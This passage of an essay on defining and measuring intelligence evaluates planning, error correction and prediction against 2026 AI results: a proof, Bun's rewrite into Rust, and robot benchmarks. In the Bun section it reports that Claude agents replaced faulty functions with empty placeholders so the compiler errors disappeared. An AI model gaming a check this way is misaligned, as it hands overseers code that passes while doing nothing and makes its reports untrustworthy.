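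For the Tower of Hanoi, this would mean asking people to dictate 1,023 moves without touching any disks. Most would probably lose their place, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't reason. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* warns against "anthropofabulation", or judging a machine or an animal against an inflated idea of what people can do.

Firestone's argument can also be abused, because a determined defender of a machine can always suggest another superficial obstacle, just as defenders of Macphail's hypothesis could always suggest another contextual variable. The sensible response is to remove the suspected obstacles and test again. A machine that then succeeds had the ability, while one that keeps failing after testers have removed every obstacle they can think of probably lacks it.

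### Following a plan

Sinha and colleagues removed two possible obstacles by giving the model both the plan and the knowledge it needed. The model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. In Hochberg's terms, the planning was already perfect, so the test measured only solving.

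All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. A constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn would give a chance of about 50%. Since the models started close to 100%, their accuracy must have dropped in later turns.

To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of the model's earlier answers. When all of those answers were correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they inserted, the more mistakes the models then made, which the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. The effect also occurred in larger models, and asking a model to check itself did not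 fully solve the problem. Each error made the next more likely, so the independence assumed in the first calculation failed for these models.

Reasoning models did not have this weakness. The accuracy of Qwen3's reasoning versions at turn 100 hardly changed even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer. They may also have worked out each turn afresh, since their written reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. Deleting old answers from the record also helped models that did not reason first, so the reasoning models may have avoided the effect of earlier mistakes without detecting them.

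Sinha and colleagues then gave leading models all the words at once and looked for the longest list that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows how rarely a model would have to make an error to reach that 80% if it went through the list once and corrected nothing.

| Model, all from 2025 | Longest list | Equivalent error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words | 1 in 9,800 |
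| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Without written reasoning, even very large models failed when given more than about six words. These results are good evidence that many failures on long tasks come from mistakes in execution. But real jobs also require making a plan, whereas adding numbers is an unusually well-defined task with one correct plan, and a model can split the list into parts and add them in any order.

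### Hochberg's entries for AI

In the 2024 version of his table of abilities, Hochberg credits AI with error correction, prediction, learning, logic and solving, but not with planning, generalisation, abstraction, creativity or completeness (reaching the whole of a goal). He credits people with all of these, and tentatively credits vertebrates and octopuses with them too.

The entry for planning was defensible at the time. That year, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues published a paper whose title began *LLMs Can't Plan*. The entry for error correction was more doubtful, at least for language models, because they had just done badly at finding their own mistakes.

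Three achievements from 2026 test the table in different ways.

### A proof

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture, which is roughly that waves can focus extremely sharply but only briefly, so at a typical moment the focusing is much milder. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension, and a day later the proof was available in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

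The central idea was a new auxiliary equation, according to Yang Liang's Chinese news report *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* (2026). The conjecture does not mention this equation, so the model had to find it and identify it as useful. This fits Hochberg's definition of planning as choosing a subgoal because it leads to the goal. It is also generalisation, since no training text contained a proof of the full conjecture.

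An earlier OpenAI release, on October 6, gives some idea of how reliably a model can do this, which a single proof cannot show. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that the company's model produced 372 results from about 4,000 open problems, or roughly 9%. About 63% of the 372 were full solutions, and another 27% settled special cases. Each result took on average about three hours of the computing available to an ordinary subscriber, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. The company later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. A 9% success rate is substantial because mathematicians had not solved these problems, and random guessing would practically never produce a long valid proof.

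OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received for the rest. The local smoothing proof is finished, but whether the goal is complete depends on whether it included people understanding the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking outside experts to organise groups to understand them.

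### A program rewritten in 11 days

Bun is a popular tool for running programs written in JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which rules out many common memory errors. The program had 535,496 lines, and Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that such projects often overrun badly, because the old program keeps changing while the team writes the new one. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes doing it in 11 days with Anthropic's Claude, mostly with an early version of Claude Fable 5. (Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner works there.)

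The rewrite worked because the agents fixed the many mistakes they made. Accuracy alone could not have produced it. If every line were a step, an agent with GPT-5's error rate on the word lists would make about 55 mistakes, and its chance of making none would be practically zero.

Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy wrote each piece of code, two others reviewed it and a fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. If two reviewers each miss 30% of mistakes independently, both miss the same mistake 9% of the time, so together they catch 91%, close to the 90% correction rate in the first calculation. Copies of one model probably miss many of the same mistakes, so together they would catch fewer.

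The agents also had checks that did not depend on Claude's judgement. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a runnable program, reported about 16,000 errors at one stage. Bun's existing tests, about a million separate checks, caught mistakes that the compiler could not. Two days after the first full test run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, and the new version eventually passed on all six platforms tested. It also works in practice, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found signs of it in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

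The rewrite is weaker evidence of planning, because Sumner made most of the plan. He chose to translate the program file by file without redesigning it, and to do it all at once. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, tried the method on three files before starting on all 1,448, and set the order of the stages. Claude did some planning within those stages, such as deciding how to rearrange parts of the program with circular dependencies.

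Sumner also had to intervene when things went wrong. Early on, the agents disrupted each other's work by running commands that hid or discarded changes. Later, when the task was to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that contained errors with empty placeholders, which removed the compiler errors but left the functions doing nothing. In Hochberg's terms, Claude had reached the subgoal without gaining anything useful for the goal. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and within a few hours the agents had stopped using placeholders. Sumner did much of the engineering in the project, which Willison calls "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering".

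### A robot and the laundry

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models on ten tasks with a simulated robot that has 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it had written. The testers then scored each model on ten new scenes with a different room, lighting, layout and details, such as a different melody or chess puzzle. This tests generalisation directly, but only within each kind of task.

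GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. But the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher in 90 attempts, and none got all the laundry into the washing machine.

These models could very likely plan how to do the laundry, but presumably failed at picking up and moving soft, awkward objects. Hochberg expects solving to evolve before planning, but the order seems to be reversed in household robots, because the models learned from text what to do with laundry long before they could pick it up.

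The gap is closing. In a test on a real two-armed robot, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in an average of 41.2% of attempts across 16 tasks, compared with 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier, according to QbitAI's *GPT-6.2 Astra Hits Embodied Models Hard Again* (2026), another Chinese news report. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 earlier attempts. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) now ranks two general language models above every system designed to control robots, although most tasks with real robots remain unsolved.

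Hochberg's table therefore needs changing. AI can now plan and generalise, and the best models did both in the proof and in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Completeness is more mixed, since the same generation of models can finish a proof but leave a laundry task unfinished. A single entry for "AI" hides this difference and groups a chess program with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Where the system ends

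People and tools contributed to all three achievements, in different ways.

| | Proof | Bun | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the goal | The company | The engineer | The testers |
| Who made the plan | The model, as far as is known | Mostly the engineer | The model |
| Who carried it out | The model | Copies of Claude | The model, through the robot |
| What could reveal errors | The model's own checks and Lean | The compiler, tests, Claude and the engineer | The camera and practice attempts |

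A reasonable rule is to count whatever a system can take to a new task as part of the system, and whatever someone prepares for one particular task as help. The notes a model writes while practising with the robot belong to the system, as a slime mould's trail does. Lean works for any proof someone can express in it, so it is fair to assess a model together with Lean. Sumner's plan for Bun counts as help because it was specific to that task.

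Bun's tests are harder to classify. People wrote them for this one program, so the rule counts them as help, and without them the agents would have missed many errors. But the tests mostly specified what the finished program should do, much as a person chooses a thermostat's setting, and we still say that the thermostat corrects the temperature. Claude deserves credit for the repairs and for the errors its reviewers found, but not for knowing what a correct version of Bun would do.

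Even with a clear boundary, one can't always divide the credit between a model and its tools. Suppose a model finishes 80% of tasks with a set of tools and 10% without them, while the tools finish none by themselves. Adding the model to the tools raises success by 80 points, and adding the tools to the model raises it by 70. These gains add up to 150 points, so they can't both be shares of the 80% success rate, and 70 of the 80 points depend on using the model and tools together.

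The effect of changing the model is easier to measure. On the two-armed robot, replacing GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra roughly doubled the success rate on the same tasks, and most of that gain presumably came from the model. Testers can also keep the model and change how it controls the robot. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra. When the model could only choose from a list of ready-made movements, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easy test. It succeeded 90% of the time on a harder test when it controlled the robot more directly, using what it saw, so anyone judging the model by the first result alone would have badly underestimated it.

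The equivalent for Bun would be to repeat the rewrite twice, first with the same instructions and a weaker model, and then with the original model and an engineer who had never seen the program.

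## Prediction as a single definition, and the case for several

The agents that proved a theorem, rewrote Bun and steered a robot all run on language models, which developers first train only to predict the next piece of text. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues in his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?* that prediction is fundamental to intelligence, the brain and life. He recalls that nobody expected next-word prediction to produce real AI, but in 2021 it seemed to have done so with Google's LaMDA model.

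Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks intelligence doesn't depend on any particular material and has continued unbroken from the first self-copying molecules to modern AI, according to Poggio Lab's *Interview Blaise Agüera y Arcas*. In his view, language models therefore have intelligence and don't just imitate it. In *Life Intelligence Consciousness*, he rejects the view that a model, whatever it does, can only be an imitation of an intelligent being.

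Harvard Gazette's *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025) describes a talk that included an experiment on the origin of life. The experiment began with random bytes in a programming language with only eight instructions. After a few million interactions, programs appeared that copied themselves and grew more complex. The experiment is stronger as a model of how life might have begun than as evidence about prediction, because a program can copy itself without anticipating anything.

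### Measuring intelligence by prediction

Agüera y Arcas builds on the idea that the brain evolved to predict the future. In one theory, predictive processing, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back only the errors. An animal can reduce an error by changing its prediction or by changing the world. Someone who expects to be warm but feels cold can conclude that the heating is off, or get up and turn it on.

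In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), the computer scientist David Gamez admitted that there was little evidence for such theories, although they fit what we know about the brain. He also favours measuring intelligence by prediction because many intelligence tests involve finding the next item in a series. He argues that success at goals may have little to do with intelligence, since people find it rewarding to drink beer and watch Netflix, and clever people often choose goals they are less likely to reach. This objection applies mainly to judging people and animals by their own goals, whereas in Legg and Hutter's formula the environment sets the rewards.

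Gamez compares a system's predictions with its own later internal states. If a small robot, a dog and a person are in a room, the robot senses only the distances of objects at its own height, the dog smells things the person can't, and the person sees colours the dog can't. It would be unfair to ask the person to predict those smells or the dog to predict those colours.

If a system gives outcome $i$ a probability of $p_i$, and the actual probability is $q_i$, the match between them is

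$$m=1-\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\sqrt{\sum_i\left(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\right)^2}$$

A perfect prediction has a match of 1. If the real chance of rain is 90%, a forecast of 50% has a match of 0.68. The score for one environment is

$$\frac{K}{L}\sum m$$

The sum covers the system's predictions in every situation it can tell apart. $L$ is the length of all the predictions written out, and $K$ is their length after compression, so predictions that follow a simple pattern count for less.

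Scaling the score by how far the predictions compress can favour the wrong system. Suppose there are 1,000 numbered doors with food behind the even ones. An animal that knows the rule gets all 1,000 right, but if its predictions compress to 5% of their length, it scores only 50. An animal that guesses at random gets about 500 right and scores about 500, because random guesses hardly compress at all. Gamez suggests first subtracting the number of correct predictions expected from random guessing, which changes the scores to 25 and 0. He presents this as a possible improvement, but the measure needs it to rank the two animals correctly.

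He also points out that a system could fill its memory with counters that go up by one at every step, predict them perfectly and score highly in every environment. He suggests giving less weight to internal states that have little connection with the outside world. Gamez (2025), in *P*, presents a later version that also takes account of how complex the environment looks to the system. He tested it on an agent in a virtual maze and another that predicted series of data. He hopes it will put people, animals and AI on a single scale where "twice as intelligent" would make sense.

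### A forecaster that cannot act

A weather program predicts well but can't act on its predictions. Gamez's measure would make it intelligent about weather and little else, much as he says that machine-learning systems are superhuman in their own areas but not in others. He thinks leaving action out of the measure is an advantage. Suppose two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock 50 metres, but only one is strong enough to carry it out. A measure based on rewards would rate the strong one as more intelligent, although they differ only in strength.

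That is convincing about the rock, but the weather program differs from the weak agent. The weak agent has predicted what would happen if it pushed the rock in various ways and has chosen the best, whereas the weather program has no actions to choose between. The example therefore supports giving credit for predicting the results of actions one could take, but not necessarily for other predictions.

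In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) imagines two people who both predict rain, but only one takes an umbrella. If intelligence is only prediction, they are equally intelligent, and Chen thinks this is a serious fault in the definition.

### Chen's comparison of six definitions

Chen judges each definition by Carnap's four requirements, applied to both people and AI. Chen rejects any definition that does very badly on even one requirement, then chooses the remaining definition that best balances all four. To judge fruitfulness, Chen asks whether researchers would have the resources to test the definition and whether systems that do well in the test also do well in the real world.

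| Intelligence as | Main advantage | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| IQ score | Long and useful record with people | Leaves out babies, animals and anyone who can't take the test |
| Solving complex problems | Close to how developers test AI | "Complex" means different things for different systems |
| Maximising reward | Very simple | The same reward matters more to some than to others |
| Adapting to environments | Simple, and popular with experts | Includes bacteria, and neglects planning ahead |
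| Efficient learning | Draws attention to how AI systems learn | Makes children more intelligent than adults |
| Prediction | Simple and easy to check | Includes weather programs, and doesn't explain why anyone acts |

Some of Chen's judgments are too quick. Chen says that Chollet's definition, which is based on efficient learning, assumes unlimited data, but Chollet's formula divides by experience because experience is limited. Chen also puts little weight on a 2018 survey by Monett and Lewis, in which 56% of respondents agreed with Wang's definition, the highest share for any of nine definitions. Although popularity is not one of Carnap's criteria, the survey is some evidence that Wang's definition meets one of them, resemblance to existing use.

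Under Chen's Extended Predictive Hypothesis, an intelligent system must predict the future accurately and also benefit from its predictions. It makes "spontaneous" predictions by simulating events without an outside trigger, as when someone plans a journey. It makes "reactive" predictions by quickly recognising a pattern, as when someone jumps out of the way of a truck. "Gainability", the ability to benefit, consists of thinking of possible actions and judging the value of their results. For example, two people may both foresee a good olive harvest. One uses less oil until the price falls, while the other reserves the olive presses and rents them out at a profit. Chen considers the second person more intelligent.

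The addition excludes the weather program, but it makes intelligence depend on the stakes. Suppose carrying an umbrella is 1 unit of bother and getting soaked is 10, so an umbrella is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above 10%. Ann can tell days with a 20% chance of rain from equally common days with an 80% chance. Bob thinks the chance is always 50%. Both always carry an umbrella, so Ann gains nothing from her better forecasts. If getting soaked is only 2 units of bother, Ann leaves her umbrella at home on the 20% days and averages 0.7 units, while Bob averages 1 whether or not he carries his. Ann now benefits from her predictions, although she predicts no better than before.

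Benefit also depends on strength, which raises the problem of the rock again. Chen agrees that a person inside a superhumanly strong robot would solve more problems without being more intelligent, and proposes testing everyone in a simulated world with the same physical abilities. In one test, people and AI systems would say when to hang out the washing and when to bring it in, and the tester would check how wet it was. This is a sensible way to measure prediction and benefit separately, but Chen has no rule for combining them. Chen also says that people who predict poorly can be highly intelligent if they think of many possible actions, which is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires accurate prediction.

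In January 2026 Chen concluded that existing AI agents were not intelligent, because they lacked spontaneous prediction or gainability. Models that plan their way through the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 now clearly predict the results of moves they have not made. They need a prompt to start, but so does a person taking an exam, so needing one does not rule out spontaneous prediction. Gainability is harder to judge, because it is unclear whether the models benefit from winning. Chen says a system benefits when it advances something it values, so the answer depends on whether a goal acquired in training counts as a value.

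### Success through fixed responses

A tick waits on a plant until it detects butyric acid, a chemical that mammals give off, and then lets go. It often lands on an animal and feeds. A supporter of predictive processing can call the tick's response a prediction that blood is near, and can even treat a thermostat's setting as a prediction of the room's temperature.

That makes the definition very broad and blurs the difference between a forecast and a goal. If the forecast for a room is 20°C and it turns out to be 15°C, the forecast was wrong and the forecaster should change it. But when a thermostat is set to 20°C in a 15°C room, the room should warm up to match the setting.

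In 2022, Tjøstheim and Stephens proposed a stricter standard, in which the ability to transfer accurate predictions from one context to another is central to general intelligence. New Caledonian crows meet it when they bend a wire into a hook to reach food in an experiment. As far as anyone knows, the tick does not. The predictions also need to be specific enough to act on, since a crow that correctly expects food somewhere in the forest still doesn't know where to look.

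Chen requires the benefit to come from the system's own predictions, which should exclude purely inborn behaviour. But a reactive prediction follows a trigger and happens only once, so it can look just like a reflex. One way to tell them apart is to change the consequences of the response. The archaeologists Abigail Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, describe squirrels that freeze in front of cars. Freezing hides them from predators that notice movement, but it doesn't protect them from cars, and a squirrel that predicted what the car would do would run instead.

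Other animals give better evidence of prediction, of a kind nobody has found in ticks. *Portia* spiders plan a complicated route to their prey and follow it even when they can no longer see the prey. When a rat that has learned a Y-shaped maze pauses at the fork, cells in its hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, fire as if the rat were already moving.

### Whether intelligence needs life

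Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic (2025), in *Cognition and Intelligence*, contrasts a human-centred tradition, which defines cognition as mental processes such as memory and reasoning, with a life-centred one, which defines it as the processes by which living things maintain themselves and make sense of their surroundings. Dodig Crnkovic (2026), in *Cognition and Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, takes the life-centred view and defines intelligence as how competently a living system solves problems when conditions are new, disturbed or uncertain. On this view, current AI can have "engineered or derivative intelligence" but isn't cognitive in the biological sense.

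This account also includes prediction, because living things use models of themselves and their environment to guide what they do. It differs from Agüera y Arcas's on whether a predictor must also keep itself alive to count as intelligent. A cell may die if it predicts badly, but predicting the wrong word does a language model no harm.

This view implies that a slime mould has cognition and GPT-6 Astra does not, although GPT-6 Astra can solve far more problems. "Derivative" can't just mean that the ability came from somewhere else, because the flatworms that grew barium-tolerant heads may have relied on responses that their ancestors evolved. Since the definition of cognition depends on self-maintenance, a future machine that maintained and repaired itself might qualify.

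### Generality in place of intelligence

Three researchers at the University of Copenhagen would rather stop measuring intelligence. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, find three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI. Generality means that a system should do many things well. Stability means that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and realism means that a real underlying property explains success. They want to keep only generality, which they define as

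$$E_G(M)=\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\left[f_M(t)\right]$$

Here $f_M(t)$ is how well model $M$ does on task $t$, and $Q$ sets how often each task occurs. Generality is therefore average performance over a chosen mixture of tasks.

They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three games. Another decides in advance that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the games make incompatible demands. But they made up this failure, so it isn't evidence that no such ability exists.

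Like the AGI Score, the average can hide a failure at one task behind high scores on others. As with Legg and Hutter's measure, changing the weights can reverse a ranking. Dhar and colleagues recognise that averages can mislead and add the measure of generality that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed in 2021. Dhar and colleagues' first definition largely renames Legg and Hutter's, replacing its simplicity weights with $Q$.

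Their evidence against intelligence tests is that models with higher scores on ARC-AGI do not always do better on LMArena, where people choose the answers they prefer. This shows that neither score reliably predicts performance on everything, but LMArena scores may partly reflect the style of the answers. Ilić and Gignac found that scores on many other tests are strongly correlated.

Dhar and colleagues also use a theorem to argue for testing on many tasks. Roughly, evidence from $n$ tasks reduces the possible error in estimating future performance by a factor of $\sqrt n$, so with 16 tasks it is a quarter of what it would be with one. The theorem applies only if future tasks come from the same mixture. To predict success on a different mixture, a tester has to assume that the old and new tasks share some requirements. Zhou and colleagues make this assumption when they rate questions by the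 reasoning and knowledge needed to answer them, which brings back a modest form of realism.

### Intelligence as a human label

Desmond and Haslam think it is a mistake to search for one property underlying intelligence. In their view, intelligence is a label for a mixture of traits that helped our ancestors survive, such as planning, communicating and making tools. Recognising these traits in others helped them decide whom to copy, befriend or avoid. They compare intelligence to a rainbow, which is real but exists only for someone standing in the right place.

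They say we notice intelligence when someone solves a problem in a way that surprises us. The standard measure of surprise is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the observer assigned to the event. If you thought a spider had a one in eight chance of finding its way to hidden prey, its success gives you 3 bits of surprise. Once you have read about *Portia* spiders and expect success half the time, the same event gives only 1 bit. Prediction is also central to this account, but the observer makes the prediction.

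This explains the "AI effect", the tendency to stop calling something intelligent once a machine can do it. It works less well as a definition of intelligence, since we still call a chess grandmaster intelligent after a win that everyone expected. Observers may also disagree about whether to call a spider intelligent, much as they disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal, but whether the spider can follow a route to prey it can't see doesn't depend on the observer.

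More importantly, they claim that the traits go together in people but not necessarily elsewhere. A child who uses tools skilfully can usually also count and understand what others think, because these abilities develop together, but a sea otter that uses tools may be unable to do either. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* calls the opposite assumption a "linear model", in which all intelligent beings have at least a rough place on one scale. Predictions of an "intelligence explosion" in AI need such a scale because they treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow explosively.

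### Which disagreements are real

Researchers who define intelligence differently could all be right about the same AI agent. Suppose the agent has just finished an unfamiliar game. Gamez would ask how well it predicted the result of each move, and Chen would also ask whether it benefited. Dhar and colleagues would test it on other tasks. Dodig-Crnkovic would say that it isn't alive, and Desmond and Haslam would say that its success impresses us only because we didn't expect it.

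These accounts do conflict over some things. Gamez recommends a different score from Dhar and colleagues, and researchers could test which better forecasts success on new tasks. Agüera y Arcas thinks intelligence has a single nature, and Desmond and Haslam deny it. If skill at prediction in one area correlated with skill at prediction in most others, across many species and machines, that would support Agüera y Arcas. The language models that could plan the laundry but not load the washing machine are evidence for Desmond and Haslam's view.

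The slime mould and Bug1 are apparent counterexamples to the claim that all intelligent systems predict. The slime mould gets round a barrier by avoiding its own trail, and Bug1 does so by following the wall. Neither obviously predicts anything. A defender of the claim can stretch the word "prediction" to cover them, but then it also covers thermostats. The defender can instead deny that they are intelligent, but that makes the claim partly true by definition.

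It is more plausible that a system needs prediction to solve many unfamiliar problems quickly. The qualifier "quickly" is necessary because natural selection has produced eyes, wings and immune systems without foresight, but only over an enormous number of generations.

Chen uses Carnap's method to look for one definition, but when Carnap applied it to probability, he arrived at two. He found that people used the word both for how strongly evidence supports a claim and for how often something happens in the long run, and argued that no broader concept covered both. He kept both and gave them separate names. They are still connected, since the share of similar past days on which it rained is a good guide to how confident a forecaster should be about rain tomorrow.
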